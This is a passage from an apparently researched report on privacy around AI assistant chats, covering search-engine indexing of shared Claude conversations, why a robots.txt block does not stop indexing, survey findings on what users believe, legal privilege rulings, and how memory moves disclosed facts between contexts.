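Anthropic had already written a better warning for a different feature, *artifacts*, which are documents, small apps and other files that users make inside Claude and can publish. Users publishing an artifact saw a warning that it would be "potentially visible in search engine results". In much of the argument online, people confused the two features. *Claude chats and workspaces turn up on Google, revealing avoidable privacy flaw* (Ancell, 2026) quotes developers who blamed users for ignoring a plain warning, but those developers were thinking of the warning for artifacts.

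Most of the people involved seem to have been sharing work with colleagues or a chat with a friend, though some of the artifacts, such as personal websites, were clearly meant for the public. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Think before you link* (2026), considers it reasonable to read "anyone with a link" as meaning only the people who receive the link.

In 2025, Google estimated that it had indexed just under 600 Claude conversations. Several identified the user, and some contained the names and email addresses of a company's staff. Uploaded files stayed private, though Claude's replies sometimes quoted from them. In 2026, Dupré saw more alarming material, including what appeared to be a detailed medical report on a real patient, clinical trial results with patients' names, reviews of employees, and the names and phone numbers of primary-school children. *A trove of users’ seemingly private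 conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) also cites reports of keys to cryptocurrency wallets.

The size of the second exposure is uncertain. A BBC report carried by Hiru News mentions more than 200 conversations. WIRED found about 612 results on Bing after Google had stopped showing any. *Claude AI users' chats found to be publicly available online* (Clarke, 2026) reports that Reddit users discovered thousands. These figures come from different search engines at different times, and artifacts may have inflated some of them.

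Anthropic took much the same position both times. It said that it gives search engines no directory of shared chats, and that a link appears in search results only after someone posts it where a search engine can find it. In 2026 a spokeswoman said the links were "not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves", and the company told Dupré that the system was working as intended. Google replied that websites decide which pages are public and that it follows their instructions about indexing. By Monday 27 July, two days after Reddit users raised the alarm, the chats had largely disappeared from Google's results. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* reported that artifacts were still appearing that afternoon, and Mishcon de Reya could still find them in mid-August.

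Anthropic has since redesigned sharing. Its *Share a chat with specific people* says the default is now to invite named people by email, and the invitation works only for the address the user entered, even if the recipient forwards it. This option isn't yet in the mobile app. Public links remain available on personal plans, and Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* now covers search engines at length. It advises users to "treat a public link as public", even if they have sent it to only one person.

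Under the old design, a Claude link worked like the share link in the tremor example. The transmission principle changed when the user made the link, but the recipient changed only when a search engine listed it. The subject parameter also matters, because the patients and schoolchildren in the exposed files had not pressed Share and may never have used Claude.

### Why a block on crawling does not prevent listing

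Anthropic said in 2025 that it was blocking search engines from shared chats. WIRED found an archived copy of the site's rules showing that the block had been in place since at least September of that year. The chats still appeared in search results because the block doesn't control which pages are listed there.

*Crawling*, which means fetching a copy of a page, is a separate step from indexing. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to list the parts of the site that crawlers should not fetch. The owner can also use a "noindex" instruction to ask search engines to leave a page out of their results. This instruction can go in the page's code or in the header, a few lines of technical information that the server sends with the page.

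Suppose the husband of the woman with the tremor posts the link to her Claude chat on a health forum, to ask whether anyone has had the same symptom. Google's crawler fetches the forum page and finds the link. It doesn't fetch the chat, because the robots.txt file on Claude's site bars crawlers from shared chats. But Google can still list the chat's address in its search results. A noindex instruction would prevent that, but the crawler would have to fetch the page to read it. Anyone who clicks on the listed address sees the whole chat, because robots.txt only restricts crawlers.

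Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* reports that when its writer checked Claude's site on 27 July 2026, shared chats carried a noindex instruction in the header, but robots.txt kept Google from reading it. To keep a page out of search results with noindex, a site has to let Google crawl it. Google advises against combining noindex with a robots.txt block on the same page.

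The robots.txt block gave the chats some protection. When Google lists an address without having fetched the page, it has little information about it beyond the address and the words around the link, so a search for the name of the warehouse would probably not have brought up the woman's chat. The people who found the Claude chats asked the search engine for everything in that part of the site, a method that suits someone gathering chats in bulk better than a curious colleague. Search Engine Journal found that robots.txt didn't cover artifacts at all, so Google could read their contents and match them to ordinary searches.

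Google had run into the same problem with its own assistant. In September 2023, conversations with Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, appeared in Google's search results, and the Bard team used robots.txt to block crawlers. Search Engine Roundtable (2023) quoted a warning from that week that Google could still list the addresses without crawling the pages. The Bard results did disappear, but this weakness of robots.txt was publicly known almost three years before the second Claude exposure.

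### What remains disputed

It is unclear whether the noindex instruction was there before the Claude chats surfaced in July 2026. Search Engine Journal saw it on the Monday, and an independent consultant described the same conflict between the two controls on the Sunday, but the story was already spreading by then. WIRED examined a sample of the exposed pages and found no noindex tag, even after the chats had gone from Google. Both findings may be right, because the instruction can be in a header instead of a tag, and a check of the page's code alone would miss it there. Anthropic did not answer WIRED's questions about this.

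How to judge Anthropic depends on when it added the header. If the header was already in place, the company had tried to keep shared chats out of search and had made a common configuration mistake. If Anthropic added it that weekend, the company had relied for ten months after the first exposure on a control that doesn't stop search engines from listing the chats.

Nobody has established how the search engines got the addresses either. *Links to Claude Chats Were Indexed by Google and ‘Bing’*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, explains that a search engine normally gets an address when the site's owner submits it or when a page the engine has already indexed links to it. Anthropic says it submitted nothing, which leaves links that somebody posted in public. But in 2025 Martin spoke to a user who was identifiable from a work-related chat in the results, and the user denied posting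 it online.

This denial comes from one anonymous person, and people do forget where they have pasted a link. It is also compatible with Anthropic's account, because the person who received the link could have posted it. The company's help page now mentions that possibility. Chats may also have become public through tracking code on chat sites, though this is more speculative. Jazlan and colleagues found that this code often passes a chat's address or identifying number to outside companies, but none of the news reports traced an indexed chat to such a leak.

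The Next Web argues that Anthropic should have known better because Google Docs offers nearly the same sharing feature and its documents don't end up in Google's results. But the problem is older than AI assistants, and other companies have had it too. According to Pixel Envy, search engines used to index links to files on Apple's iCloud Drive, and to shared photo albums if someone had posted the link publicly. The kind of material exposed may be new, since people tell an assistant things they wouldn't put in a shared document.

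### How the cases differ

In all four cases, a chat that the user had meant for herself or a few others became available to anyone. Contextual integrity describes that outcome well, but its five parameters don't record how the recipient changed. To see how the cases differ in that respect, it helps to ask what would have prevented each exposure.

Meta built its feed to show users' chats to strangers, so a noindex instruction would not have helped those users. They needed to understand that "Share" meant "publish", and a button labelled "Post to feed" makes that somewhat clearer. ChatGPT's checkbox existed only to let search engines list chats, so removing it was the sure remedy, and OpenAI did so. Users who wanted their chats to be found lost that option.

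A working noindex instruction would have prevented most of the Grok exposure and disadvantaged almost no one except the marketers. It would also have kept Claude's chats out of the major search engines, but it would not have stopped a recipient from posting the link or an archive from saving a copy. Preventing that requires restricting who can open the page, as Anthropic now does with email invitations, and even then an invited person can take a screenshot. The developers and users who argued over who should have prevented the Claude exposure were partly disagreeing about which of these protections a share link was supposed to provide.

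All four cases also differ from an ordinary data breach, in which an intruder gets past a company's defences or a fault exposes data. CPO Magazine mentions incidents in 2023 and 2024 when ChatGPT showed some users material from other people's chats, seemingly at random, although those people had not shared anything. After the second Claude exposure, by contrast, both Mishcon de Reya and TechSpot (2026) concluded that Anthropic's systems had not been breached and that search engines had indexed pages that were open to them.

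Whether a chat was stolen or indexed by a search engine affects who is to blame more than it affects the damage. A stranger can use a password or wallet key from either. Mishcon de Reya therefore advises organisations to handle the exposure of an indexed chat through their data breach procedures, and to replace any passwords, keys or door codes in the chat even if the page no longer appears in search results.

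## What users believe, and whether a click is consent

Whether people agreed to make their chats public depends on what they thought pressing the button would do. Researchers have studied users' beliefs since 2023, mostly through small interview studies or single-country surveys, as *Beyond PII* (2025) notes. They have asked far more about training and deletion than about share links.

### Beliefs about training and deletion

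For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the summer of 2023, all but one of them ChatGPT users. They asked them to draw what happens to a message after they send it. Eight pictured the system searching the internet or a database and then writing a summary. Six, all with technical backgrounds, described a trained model producing the reply word by word. Four had almost no idea what happened, and one of them called it "some kinds of magic".

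The interviewers also asked how the company uses messages to improve the assistant, which matters more for privacy. Eight people thought their messages only helped the company judge whether an answer had been good. Ten understood that the text itself could be used for training, though two of them believed it trained a model only they used. People who think of their messages as a kind of rating have trouble imagining that their words could reappear in a stranger's chat. One woman couldn't see how the zip code she had typed could affect later answers. Fourteen of the 18 ChatGPT users had never heard that they could opt out of training.

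The products have changed since then, but a larger study found related mistakes. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the UK who used an assistant at least monthly. They left the word "privacy" out of the recruitment notice to avoid attracting unusually cautious people. They showed participants an invented settings screen and asked what switching off training would do. 54% correctly answered that the provider would leave their data out of future training but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the switch would also remove what the model had learned, and 10% thought it would do nothing.

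People were similarly confused about deletion. About three-quarters expected the provider to erase a deleted chat immediately and permanently, but OpenAI's standard deletion period is 30 days. About 43% expected the model to lose, within days at most, whatever it had learned from the chat. Providers have no practical way to do that short of retraining the model from scratch.

Most of these mistakes make a control seem stronger than it is. Someone who deletes her question about anxiety medicine may reasonably feel she has dealt with the privacy risk. Deleting chats was the most common precaution in the survey, taken by 31% of participants, while only 7% had opted out of training.

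The share of people who know that companies train on users' chats depends on how researchers ask. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 76% had already heard of it. Grosse and Ebert (2025) got a much lower figure in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. They screened a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used an assistant every week. Of these, 36% knew that their inputs could be used in training, 54% did not know, and the rest didn't believe it. More than three-quarters weren't sure whether they could opt out. Malki and colleagues suspect that many of their own participants had only a vague idea that apps use data to improve, which would explain much of the difference.

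The most recent figures come from DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), which reports that 53% of nearly 2,000 US adults didn't know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Only 25% realised that law enforcement can subpoena a chat. DuckDuckGo runs a rival chatbot and advertises it as private, so the older academic survey probably deserves more weight, though their findings are broadly similar.

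### Beliefs about who can see a chat

Malki and colleagues also asked participants about a company's staff reading a user's chat history. Once they had described the practice, 91% of participants thought it possible, but only 40% had heard of it before. The 40% figure is the better guide to what people expect while chatting, because nobody is prompting them to consider it then.

The most direct question about who sees a chat came from another commercial survey, which James Martin (2026) reported in *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public* for Exploding Topics, a site owned by the marketing-software company Semrush. Of the AI users among more than 1,000 respondents, 39% assumed their conversations were private, 40% suspected the company might save or review them, and 12% thought other people might eventually see them. More than half had not known that chats could become public on Meta's Discover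 feed.

Among users who were "very concerned" that others might see their prompts, 64% also assumed that their conversations were private. This looks contradictory, but some may have meant that their chats should be private, not that they are. A survey that asks whether people "assume" privacy can't distinguish between the two.

Still, many users are wary. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* found consistent distrust of how companies manage personal information, and 82% of its respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive. In a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, reported by The Next Web (2026), 71% agreed that AI will make their personal data less secure.

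Zaman, Joshi and Wu (2025), in *Privacy Concerns and ChatGPT*, read 426 posts and about 1,900 comments on the discussion site Reddit from November 2022 to May 2025. Some users warned each other to assume that everything is saved somewhere, compared settings, and recommended models that run on one's own computer. Others had given up and accepted the loss of privacy in exchange for convenience. The team found these posts by searching for words such as "privacy" and "distrust", so the posts come from people already thinking about the subject. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, used a broader sample of 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots. In that sample, privacy was one of the less frequent complaints, and people tended to describe it as a trade-off.

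Users often lack detailed knowledge of what happens to their data. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), 17 of 21 people who had talked to chatbots about their mental health said they had only a vague idea of how their data might be stored or used. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) surveyed 267 US users, recruited partly through social media and acquaintances, and found that many knew about privacy risks but not what to do about them. Reading the privacy policies might not have helped much, since King and colleagues found that these policies often leave out essential information. One participant in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) wanted an outside agency to verify that temporary chats really are deleted, because a company can always claim to have deleted them.

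Users can have this general suspicion and still not know what a particular button does. A woman who is sure that the provider keeps every word may believe that only her husband can open the link she is creating.

### Misread settings on Facebook

Facebook's users made comparable mistakes, which researchers could measure because Facebook recorded who was allowed to see each item. Liu, Gummadi and colleagues, in *Analyzing Facebook Privacy Settings* (2011), asked 200 users who should be able to see things they had uploaded. The settings matched the users' wishes only 37% of the time, and mismatches almost always let in more people than the user wanted. Madejski, Johnson and Bellovin, in *The Failure of Online Social Network Privacy Settings* (2011), asked 65 students which groups should see which kinds of material and looked for items whose settings went against those wishes. They showed each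 student the apparent errors, and all 65 confirmed at least one.

These studies show that people can have definite wishes about their audience and use software that doesn't follow them, without noticing. That probably carries over to assistants, but the percentages don't. Mistakes should be rarer with share links, because a link involves one chat and one decision, with an explanation on the screen at that moment, whereas a Facebook setting could apply to years of posts and was easy to forget. But Facebook users knew they were addressing an audience and only misjudged its size. Someone talking to an assistant may not have had any human reader in mind until she pressed Share, and a link comes with no list of friends to check.

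### What the user has to know

"You're not sure what you're even being asked permission for," one of Malki and colleagues' participants complained. The participant was talking about how companies handle data in general, but the complaint applies well to share buttons. Consent is always to something in particular. When the woman with the tremor makes a link for her husband, she clearly agrees to his reading the chat, but whether she has agreed to anyone else reading it depends on what she knew when she made the link.

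To give informed consent to this kind of information flow, a user needs to know four things:

- who will be able to read the chat;
- what the page will contain, including earlier messages, uploaded files and her name;
- how long it will stay up;
- how to take it down, and what taking it down won't undo.

How long sharing lasts and whether the user can withdraw it matter more for a link than in conversation, because a link keeps working after the reason for sending it has passed. To consent, the user needs to know the consequences of sharing, but she doesn't need to understand web crawlers, just as a patient can agree to an operation without knowing how to perform it.

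ChatGPT's sharing window of July 2025 met this standard in part. *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences* (Willison, 2025) includes a screenshot of the window, which was headed "Public link created". A sentence below the heading directed users to Settings to manage their shared chats. Under that was an unticked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with the caption "Allows it to be shown in web searches". The window identified the recipients, if the user understood the wording, and showed her where to go if she changed her mind. But it referred to the content only as "your chat", gave no time limit, and didn't mention that copies could survive elsewhere. The link already existed when she read that it was public, though this did no harm if she closed the window without sending it to anyone.

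Meta AI's window, which Willison captured on 3 August 2025, offered two choices. "Post to feed" would share the conversation "to the public feed so anyone can see it and engage". This described the recipients about as clearly as possible, but didn't mention that the user's profile would appear beside the chat. The other choice was to create a link to share the conversation "with specific people", which sounds safer than it probably was. Oliveira and colleagues found that in 2026 Meta's links opened for anyone who had the address. If they already worked that way in 2025, "specific people" described only the people the user meant to reach, and anyone else who had the address could also open the conversation.

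Grok's button came with no explanation in August 2025, so its users can't have agreed to more than the word "Share" ordinarily suggests.

The phrase in Claude's sharing window, "anyone with the link", is harder to assess. It is accurate, and many other products use it, but it doesn't indicate who will end up with the link. A user who has sent the link to one person may well take the phrase to mean only that person, a reading the lawyers at Mishcon de Reya thought reasonable. To see the risk, she has to imagine that person passing the link on. The word "public" in the same window should have made her pause, though a user could read the two phrases together as "public to those who have the link".

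Users also share details about other people, whom no wording in this window can reach. Zhang and colleagues closely read 200 conversations and found personal details in 106, sometimes including other people's names, email addresses and phone numbers. They had deliberately picked conversations likely to contain such details, so this isn't a rate for chats in general. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), who examined the controls of six assistants in *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms*, point out that shared data raises questions of co-ownership. A user who pastes a colleague's email can consent for herself but not for the colleague.

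### Was the wording plain enough?

Many people thought ChatGPT's wording was perfectly clear, and Willison mentions commenters who were baffled that anybody could misread it. They had a good case, because the window contained the words "public" and "web searches", the box was unticked by default, and the caption was eight words long. No design prevents every mistake, so a company can't reasonably withdraw every feature that somebody misreads.

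The size of the service also supports this argument. Willison puts ChatGPT's users at over a billion. Even if each of the nearly 100,000 chats in the larger count were a different user's mistake, that would be about one user in 10,000. But most users never open the sharing window, so the fair comparison is with the number who did, which OpenAI hasn't published.

Willison thinks the confusion was warranted. "Discoverable" is jargon, and the caption makes sense only to someone who knows, among other things, that "web searches" means Google and not a search of her own chats. Users also skip past dialog boxes to get to what they were trying to do. His best argument explains how someone could read every word and still get it wrong, which the commenters thought impossible. Hardly anyone who wants to show a chat to a friend also wants it on Google, so a sensible person could conclude that the caption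 must mean something else.

He is less convincing about Meta. He praises its labels but observes that people posted humiliating things anyway. His screenshot of the labels dates from August, while the posts were in the news in June, and he says the text may have been updated recently. The people who posted may never have seen those labels, so their posts aren't good evidence that clear wording fails.

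Part of this dispute is about blame. If the wording is clear and the user ignores it, the provider has done much of what anyone could ask, and it may be entitled to act as though she had agreed, much as a bank relies on a signature. But she may still not have agreed, because consent depends on what she understood, and clear wording is only evidence of that. "Post to feed" is fairly strong evidence, "Make this chat discoverable" is weaker, and an unexplained Share button on Grok is almost none.

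### Misunderstanding, carelessness and indifference

Suppose three people tick the box in ChatGPT's window and later find their chats on Google. Anna read the caption and thought it meant her friends could search for the chat. Ben never looked at it. Carla understood it and didn't care. Their pages look the same, but each case calls for a different response. Better wording would have helped Anna. Ben would have ignored that too, so he needed a safer default or something to slow him down. Carla didn't need any change, at least for her own sake.

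A researcher could tell Anna, Ben and Carla apart by asking each of them, just after they make the link and before explaining anything, who can now open the page. Anna and Ben would probably both get it wrong, while Carla would get it right. If the researcher then showed Anna and Ben the window again and asked them to read it, Ben would correct his answer and Anna would repeat her mistake. To check that Carla really was indifferent, the researcher could offer to take the page down. Refusing might not prove that she doesn't care, because Malki and colleagues warn that people who have given up on privacy are easily mistaken for people who never wanted it.

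Providers could test what users understand without surveying them, by showing randomly chosen users different captions, such as "Strangers will be able to find this chat on Google", and counting how many still tick the box. If far fewer did, that would suggest the old caption had misled people, though a blunt caption might also put off a few who had understood the old one but hadn't dwelt on the risk. None of the studies described here questioned people as they made a share link, and no provider has published an experiment comparing captions in this way.

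Without that kind of evidence, we can't tell from the exposed chats how often people misunderstood the button. Some chats are so intimate that it is hard to believe anyone meant to publish them, and for a particular chat that may be a sound inference. But a hundred accidental disclosures could come from 200 people who used the button, in which case half of them misunderstood it, or from 100,000, in which case one in a thousand did. The search results also leave out people who read the window and backed out, and they mix those who shared on purpose with those who didn't. Reporters, understandably, quote the most alarming pages.

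Intimate details don't always mean that someone shared a conversation by mistake, either. Someone may publish an account of her addiction because she hopes it will help others, and a shocking confession may be fiction. Zhang and colleagues faced this uncertainty with their own material, which they drew from more than 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared through a browser extension called ShareGPT. They note that it can be hard to tell whether a name in a chat is real. They also suggest that the extension's users may not have expected the public to see their conversations, but elsewhere they describe the same people as willing to share them. Either could be true of any given user, and the conversations alone aren't enough to tell which.

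## How norms of disclosure differ between contexts

People tell a doctor, a lawyer, a manager and a friend different things, and they want each to treat the information differently. The most direct experiment on the subject seems to show that people don't carry these distinctions over to AI assistants. If they did, an assistant would have to know which kind of conversation it was in to respect their wishes.

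### An experiment in which context made no difference

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users, showing each of them 30 short scenarios in which an organisation received their ChatGPT conversations. Seven details varied at random: the recipient, its country, its purpose, the topic of the chats, whether the participant had agreed or at least known, whether the chats were anonymous, and whether they still contained identifying information. For example, a participant might read that a hospital in China had received her chats about relationships to personalise advertising. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate each scenario was and how much it would concern them.

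The average rating for appropriateness was 37.6, and it hardly varied with social context. No recipient scored more than 1.3 points above or below a hospital, no purpose or topic moved the rating by more than 1.5 points, and the country made no detectable difference. Contextual integrity, which judges an information flow by the norms of its social context, would predict different ratings for a hospital and an insurance company, or for chats about health and chats about work. Only the conditions of the transfer affected the ratings noticeably. Appropriateness fell by about 4 points if nobody had told the participant, by 2 if identifying information remained, and by 1.4 if the chats weren't anonymous.

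The effect of consent is narrower than the paper suggests. Participants rated sharing about the same whether the organisation had asked their permission in advance or only informed them. They seem to have objected more to secrecy than to having no say.

The researchers think users apply one baseline norm to all sharing of their chats. This is plausible, because even the scenario with every safeguard, in which a US hospital received anonymous chats with the user's consent, scored only about 41. Another possible explanation is that some participants may reject all sharing and rate every scenario near zero, which leaves little room for a bad recipient to score lower. This floor effect could hide people's dislike of insurance companies, but it doesn't explain why hospitals and charities didn't score higher.

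Participants may also have been tired. Half of them finished the survey, including 60 ratings and several other sets of questions, in under 17.5 minutes. The recipient, country and purpose came in the first sentence of each scenario, while consent, anonymity and identifying information came in the last three sentences. Someone skimming the twentieth scenario might well have looked mainly at the end. The data are public, so anyone could check this by comparing people's first ten ratings with their last ten.

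A more serious problem is that the analysis estimated the effect of each detail separately, while contextual integrity depends on how the details combine. A hospital might reasonably use someone's health chats to assess her mental health, but it has no legitimate reason to use her work chats for advertising. The hospital's score averages sensible scenarios like the first with absurd ones like the second, so even a strong preference for the sensible ones could mostly disappear. The researchers acknowledge that their methods can't isolate more complex flows without raising the risk of false positives.

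Elsewhere in the survey, the same people rated how willing they were to have their chat history used for different purposes. On a 100-point scale, willingness averaged 63 for letting a chatbot give more personal answers and 27 for making their social media posts more popular. The two uses offer different benefits, so the comparison isn't clean, but the gap is far larger than any in the scenarios. There was another large gap in an American Foundation for the Blind survey cited in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026). For help with reading a sensitive document, 60% of respondents preferred an AI tool to a person, provided that the tool kept no images and passed none on. When the images would go to a technology company, only 17% of disabled respondents still preferred the tool.

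Finally, the experiment concerned what happens to chats afterwards and didn't test what people are willing to tell an assistant. Most participants called chatbot conversations sensitive, yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 27% their mental health. Concern and disclosure can be consistent, although the researchers describe a gap between concern and behaviour. Patients also consider their symptoms sensitive, but they tell their doctors because they trust what the doctor will do with the information. It therefore matters whether users of assistants have similar grounds for trust.

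### Medicine and mental health

Doctors and therapists keep what patients tell them confidential, with exceptions such as when someone is in serious danger. In the United States, the main law behind this norm is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, or HIPAA. It applies chiefly to health care providers, insurers and the companies that work for them, and doesn't cover most providers of general assistants. A woman's description of her tremor is therefore legally protected in her doctor's files, but usually lacks that protection when she types it into an assistant.

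*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* reports on interviews in August and September 2024 with 21 US adults who used a general assistant for mental health support at least monthly. Seven mistakenly believed that HIPAA or similar rules covered these chats. One woman had signed confidentiality papers with her therapists and assumed that she had agreed to something similar when she clicked through ChatGPT's terms.

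She had made a false prediction, which an accurate notice could correct. Another participant thought that health information should have the same protection whether he gave it to a chatbot or a counsellor. He was stating a norm, and telling him that HIPAA doesn't apply would give him no reason to abandon it.

Thirteen of the 21 participants worried about chats reaching employers, insurers or other outsiders. Medical confidentiality is meant to exclude much the same recipients, which suggests that people think about recipients when they talk about their own situation at length. Others thought emotional disclosures were less risky than sharing a credit card number. One man doubted that a hacker would find his life interesting. He may have been right, but he had told the chatbot about his weight because he didn't want to burden his wife with it, and she was the person he had been keeping it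 from.

About half the participants held something back or disguised it. One woman in her sixties or seventies asked the assistant to treat her troubles as those of a 65-year-old character in a book. The disguise might mislead a stranger who read the text, but the provider would still have the conversation under her account.

### Companionship and young people

Friends have looser norms of disclosure than doctors. They are discreet by custom, usually exchange confidences, and have limited patience. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 US adults over six months through interviews, diaries and focus groups, though not everyone took part in every stage. Several had turned to AI assistants for emotional support partly because they didn't want to wear their friends out.

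Most participants had started with work, school or practical tasks and gradually begun to confide in the assistant. One couldn't remember how the confiding had begun and noticed it only when a conversation upset her. This shift matters for privacy because a user may have chosen her settings when she was writing cover letters, and nothing prompts her to reconsider them when she starts writing about her marriage.

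Participants in a study by Vecchione and colleagues told assistants things they wouldn't tell another person, largely because an assistant doesn't judge them. Not being judged doesn't make a conversation confidential, though the two are easy to confuse. One participant felt no shame when talking to the chatbot, but noted that anyone who wanted to know their deepest fears could log in and read their questions. Participants who knew more about how companies handle data were not reliably more worried or careful. Vecchione and colleagues attribute much of this to a lack of alternatives, since several participants had lost access to therapy or couldn't afford it.

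Several people chose Claude because Anthropic's stated protections at the time included not linking sessions. Claude now has a memory feature that can link them. Friends can also change how discreet they are, but a company can change the terms for everyone who confides in its assistant with a single product decision.

For teenagers, the closest human counterpart may be a school counsellor, who keeps most confidences from parents but tells them about a threat to the child's life. OpenAI's safety alerts to parents with linked accounts roughly follow that norm. A good counsellor also explains the exception before the teenager starts talking. The survey experiment and the interview studies included only adults, so their findings don't show whether teenagers expect an assistant to be as discreet as a counsellor or as private as a diary.

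### Legal advice

Besides attorney-client privilege, US law has the *work product* doctrine, which generally keeps material prepared for litigation, such as notes on strategy, from the other side. Bradley Heppner, the executive who worked on his fraud defence with Claude, claimed both protections for about 31 documents that FBI agents had seized from his home.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) rejected Heppner's claims of privilege and work product protection. Anthropic's privacy policy was only one of his reasons for refusing privilege. He also noted that Claude isn't a lawyer and that Heppner's lawyers hadn't asked him to use it. If they had, the judge wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent. He refused work product protection because in his view the doctrine protects a lawyer's thinking, and Heppner had written the documents on his own initiative.

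A footnote in the opinion may affect more people. Rakoff held that even if some of what Heppner typed came from his lawyers and was privileged, he gave up the privilege by sharing that information with Claude and Anthropic. On that reasoning, a client who pastes her lawyer's email into an assistant to ask what it means may lose protection for the email. Curl and Kshirsagar see a similar danger for a defendant who uses an AI translator, and they argue that the ruling threatens people's access to legal help.

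Other courts have been more willing to protect AI conversations as work product. According to the law firm Gray Reed, a federal judge in Michigan had protected a self-represented litigant's AI use only days before Rakoff's written opinion. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes how Judge Grant Dorfman of that court, in June 2026, privately reviewed ChatGPT conversations that the plaintiff in a commercial dispute had withheld. He found them protected. Haynes Boone's *Work Product Protection Can Extend to a Litigant's AI Conversations* reports that he sided with the Michigan ruling and another from Colorado, and expressly rejected Rakoff's approach. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a New York court departed from Rakoff's approach within days.

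The wording of the rules explains part of the disagreement. Texas protects material prepared "by or for a party", which ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic evidence, considers broader than the federal rule. The user's role also matters. In a case against Shell that ACEDS describes, the court let the other side obtain an expert witness's prompts.

The judges also treated disclosure to an outsider differently. When Rakoff considered confidentiality, he treated giving information to Anthropic like giving it to any other third party. According to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins, the Texas decision depended partly on whether the conversations were likely to reach an adversary. That test is much closer to contextual integrity, because it depends on who would receive the information rather than whether anyone had.

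By mid-2026, the protection for a chat about a lawsuit depended on the court, the user's role and perhaps whether a lawyer had suggested the chat. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists other questions the Heppner ruling left open, such as whether a non-public AI tool or a different provider's privacy policy would change the result. A woman who asks an assistant about leaving her husband, long before either spouse considers going to court, probably has neither protection, although a lawyer could have given her privileged advice at that stage.

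Most respondents in DuckDuckGo's survey didn't realise that law enforcement can subpoena a chat. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that the Washington Post found chat histories in 12 legal cases. That is a small number compared with the hundreds of millions of users, but someone deciding what to type can't know whether a later dispute will make it relevant.

### Work

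Employees generally tell their employer what the job requires and keep the rest to themselves. One disabled person whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed had worked for the same employer for five and a half years without either side mentioning the diagnosis. The participant applied the same need-to-know rule to ChatGPT, telling it about using a wheelchair but not about the condition that required it.

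A ChatGPT account supplied by an employer keeps chats out of training by default, but it also lets the employer's administrators open them. The woman with the tremor suspects that her forklift is to blame, so a work account is probably the worse place for her to ask about it, despite its better training policy.

Ogletree Deakins suggests that employers may want to monitor employees' interactions with AI to protect legal privilege and confidentiality. This could protect the company's secrets but reduce the employee's privacy. Both interests are legitimate, but an assistant will mislead the employee if it tells her the chat is "confidential" without saying from whom.

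The provider can also be an employer. Another of Taheri and colleagues' participants had written about a disability in an assistant's settings and then applied for an internship at the company behind the assistant. After a quick rejection, the participant wondered whether the company had looked at the chats, though there's no evidence that it had. The assistant had needed the information to be useful, but the participant now had to think of the same company as a recruiter.

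### Two recipients in one conversation

In a study published in September 2026, Taheri and colleagues found this double role throughout their interviews with 12 US adults. Six participants thought mainly about the assistant and disclosed more freely to it than to people. One of them, who is blind, would rather disclose this to an assistant than to a rideshare driver, because drivers had cancelled rides after learning of it. Three others thought mainly about the company that stores the chats and disclosed less than they would to a person they trusted.

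The participants had detailed norms for what to tell the assistant, and could describe which task justified which disclosure and how to word it. Six first described a practical need, such as text that works with a screen reader, instead of a diagnosis. Their norms for the company were much less detailed. Five people, from both sides of the divide, accepted further use of their information as long as it wasn't tied to their identity and the use served some common good.

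This may explain the puzzling result of the survey experiment. The scenarios covered only what happens to chats after the company has them, and people's norms about that seem to be general and mostly about safeguards. They might still have specific norms about what to tell an assistant and how it should use the information. Twelve interviews are too few to establish this. Two of the three people who focused on the company were also among the lightest users, so inexperience might explain some of the difference.

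### Memory as a flow between contexts

Memory makes it harder for an assistant to follow norms of disclosure, because a fact that someone disclosed for one task becomes available for every later one. The transmission principle changes from "for this purpose" to something like "for any purpose", even though the sender and recipient stay the same.

Seven of the 12 participants welcomed memory, since it spared them from explaining their disability again and again. For people who type slowly, it is closer to an accessibility feature than a convenience. But it also put information where they didn't want it, and Taheri and colleagues describe three ways in which this happened:

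- An assistant applied one fact too widely. After a participant mentioned having caregivers, every reminder to drink water came with advice to have them loosen the bottle cap.
- An assistant attributed a fact to the wrong person. One participant did research for clients and found the assistant treating a client's details as the participant's own.
- A fact crossed a boundary that the user had set up on purpose. Someone who kept a separate nutrition persona asked the same assistant about dinner with a friend, and it objected that the restaurant didn't suit the diet.

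Most participants found such lapses more annoying than harmful, and an irrelevant reminder is arguably bad service rather than a violation of privacy. But the information can also reach other people. The interviewer, who is disabled herself, had seen an assistant insert a stored fact about her typing speed into unrelated emails. If she hadn't noticed, the recipients would have learned something about her body that she had no reason to tell them.

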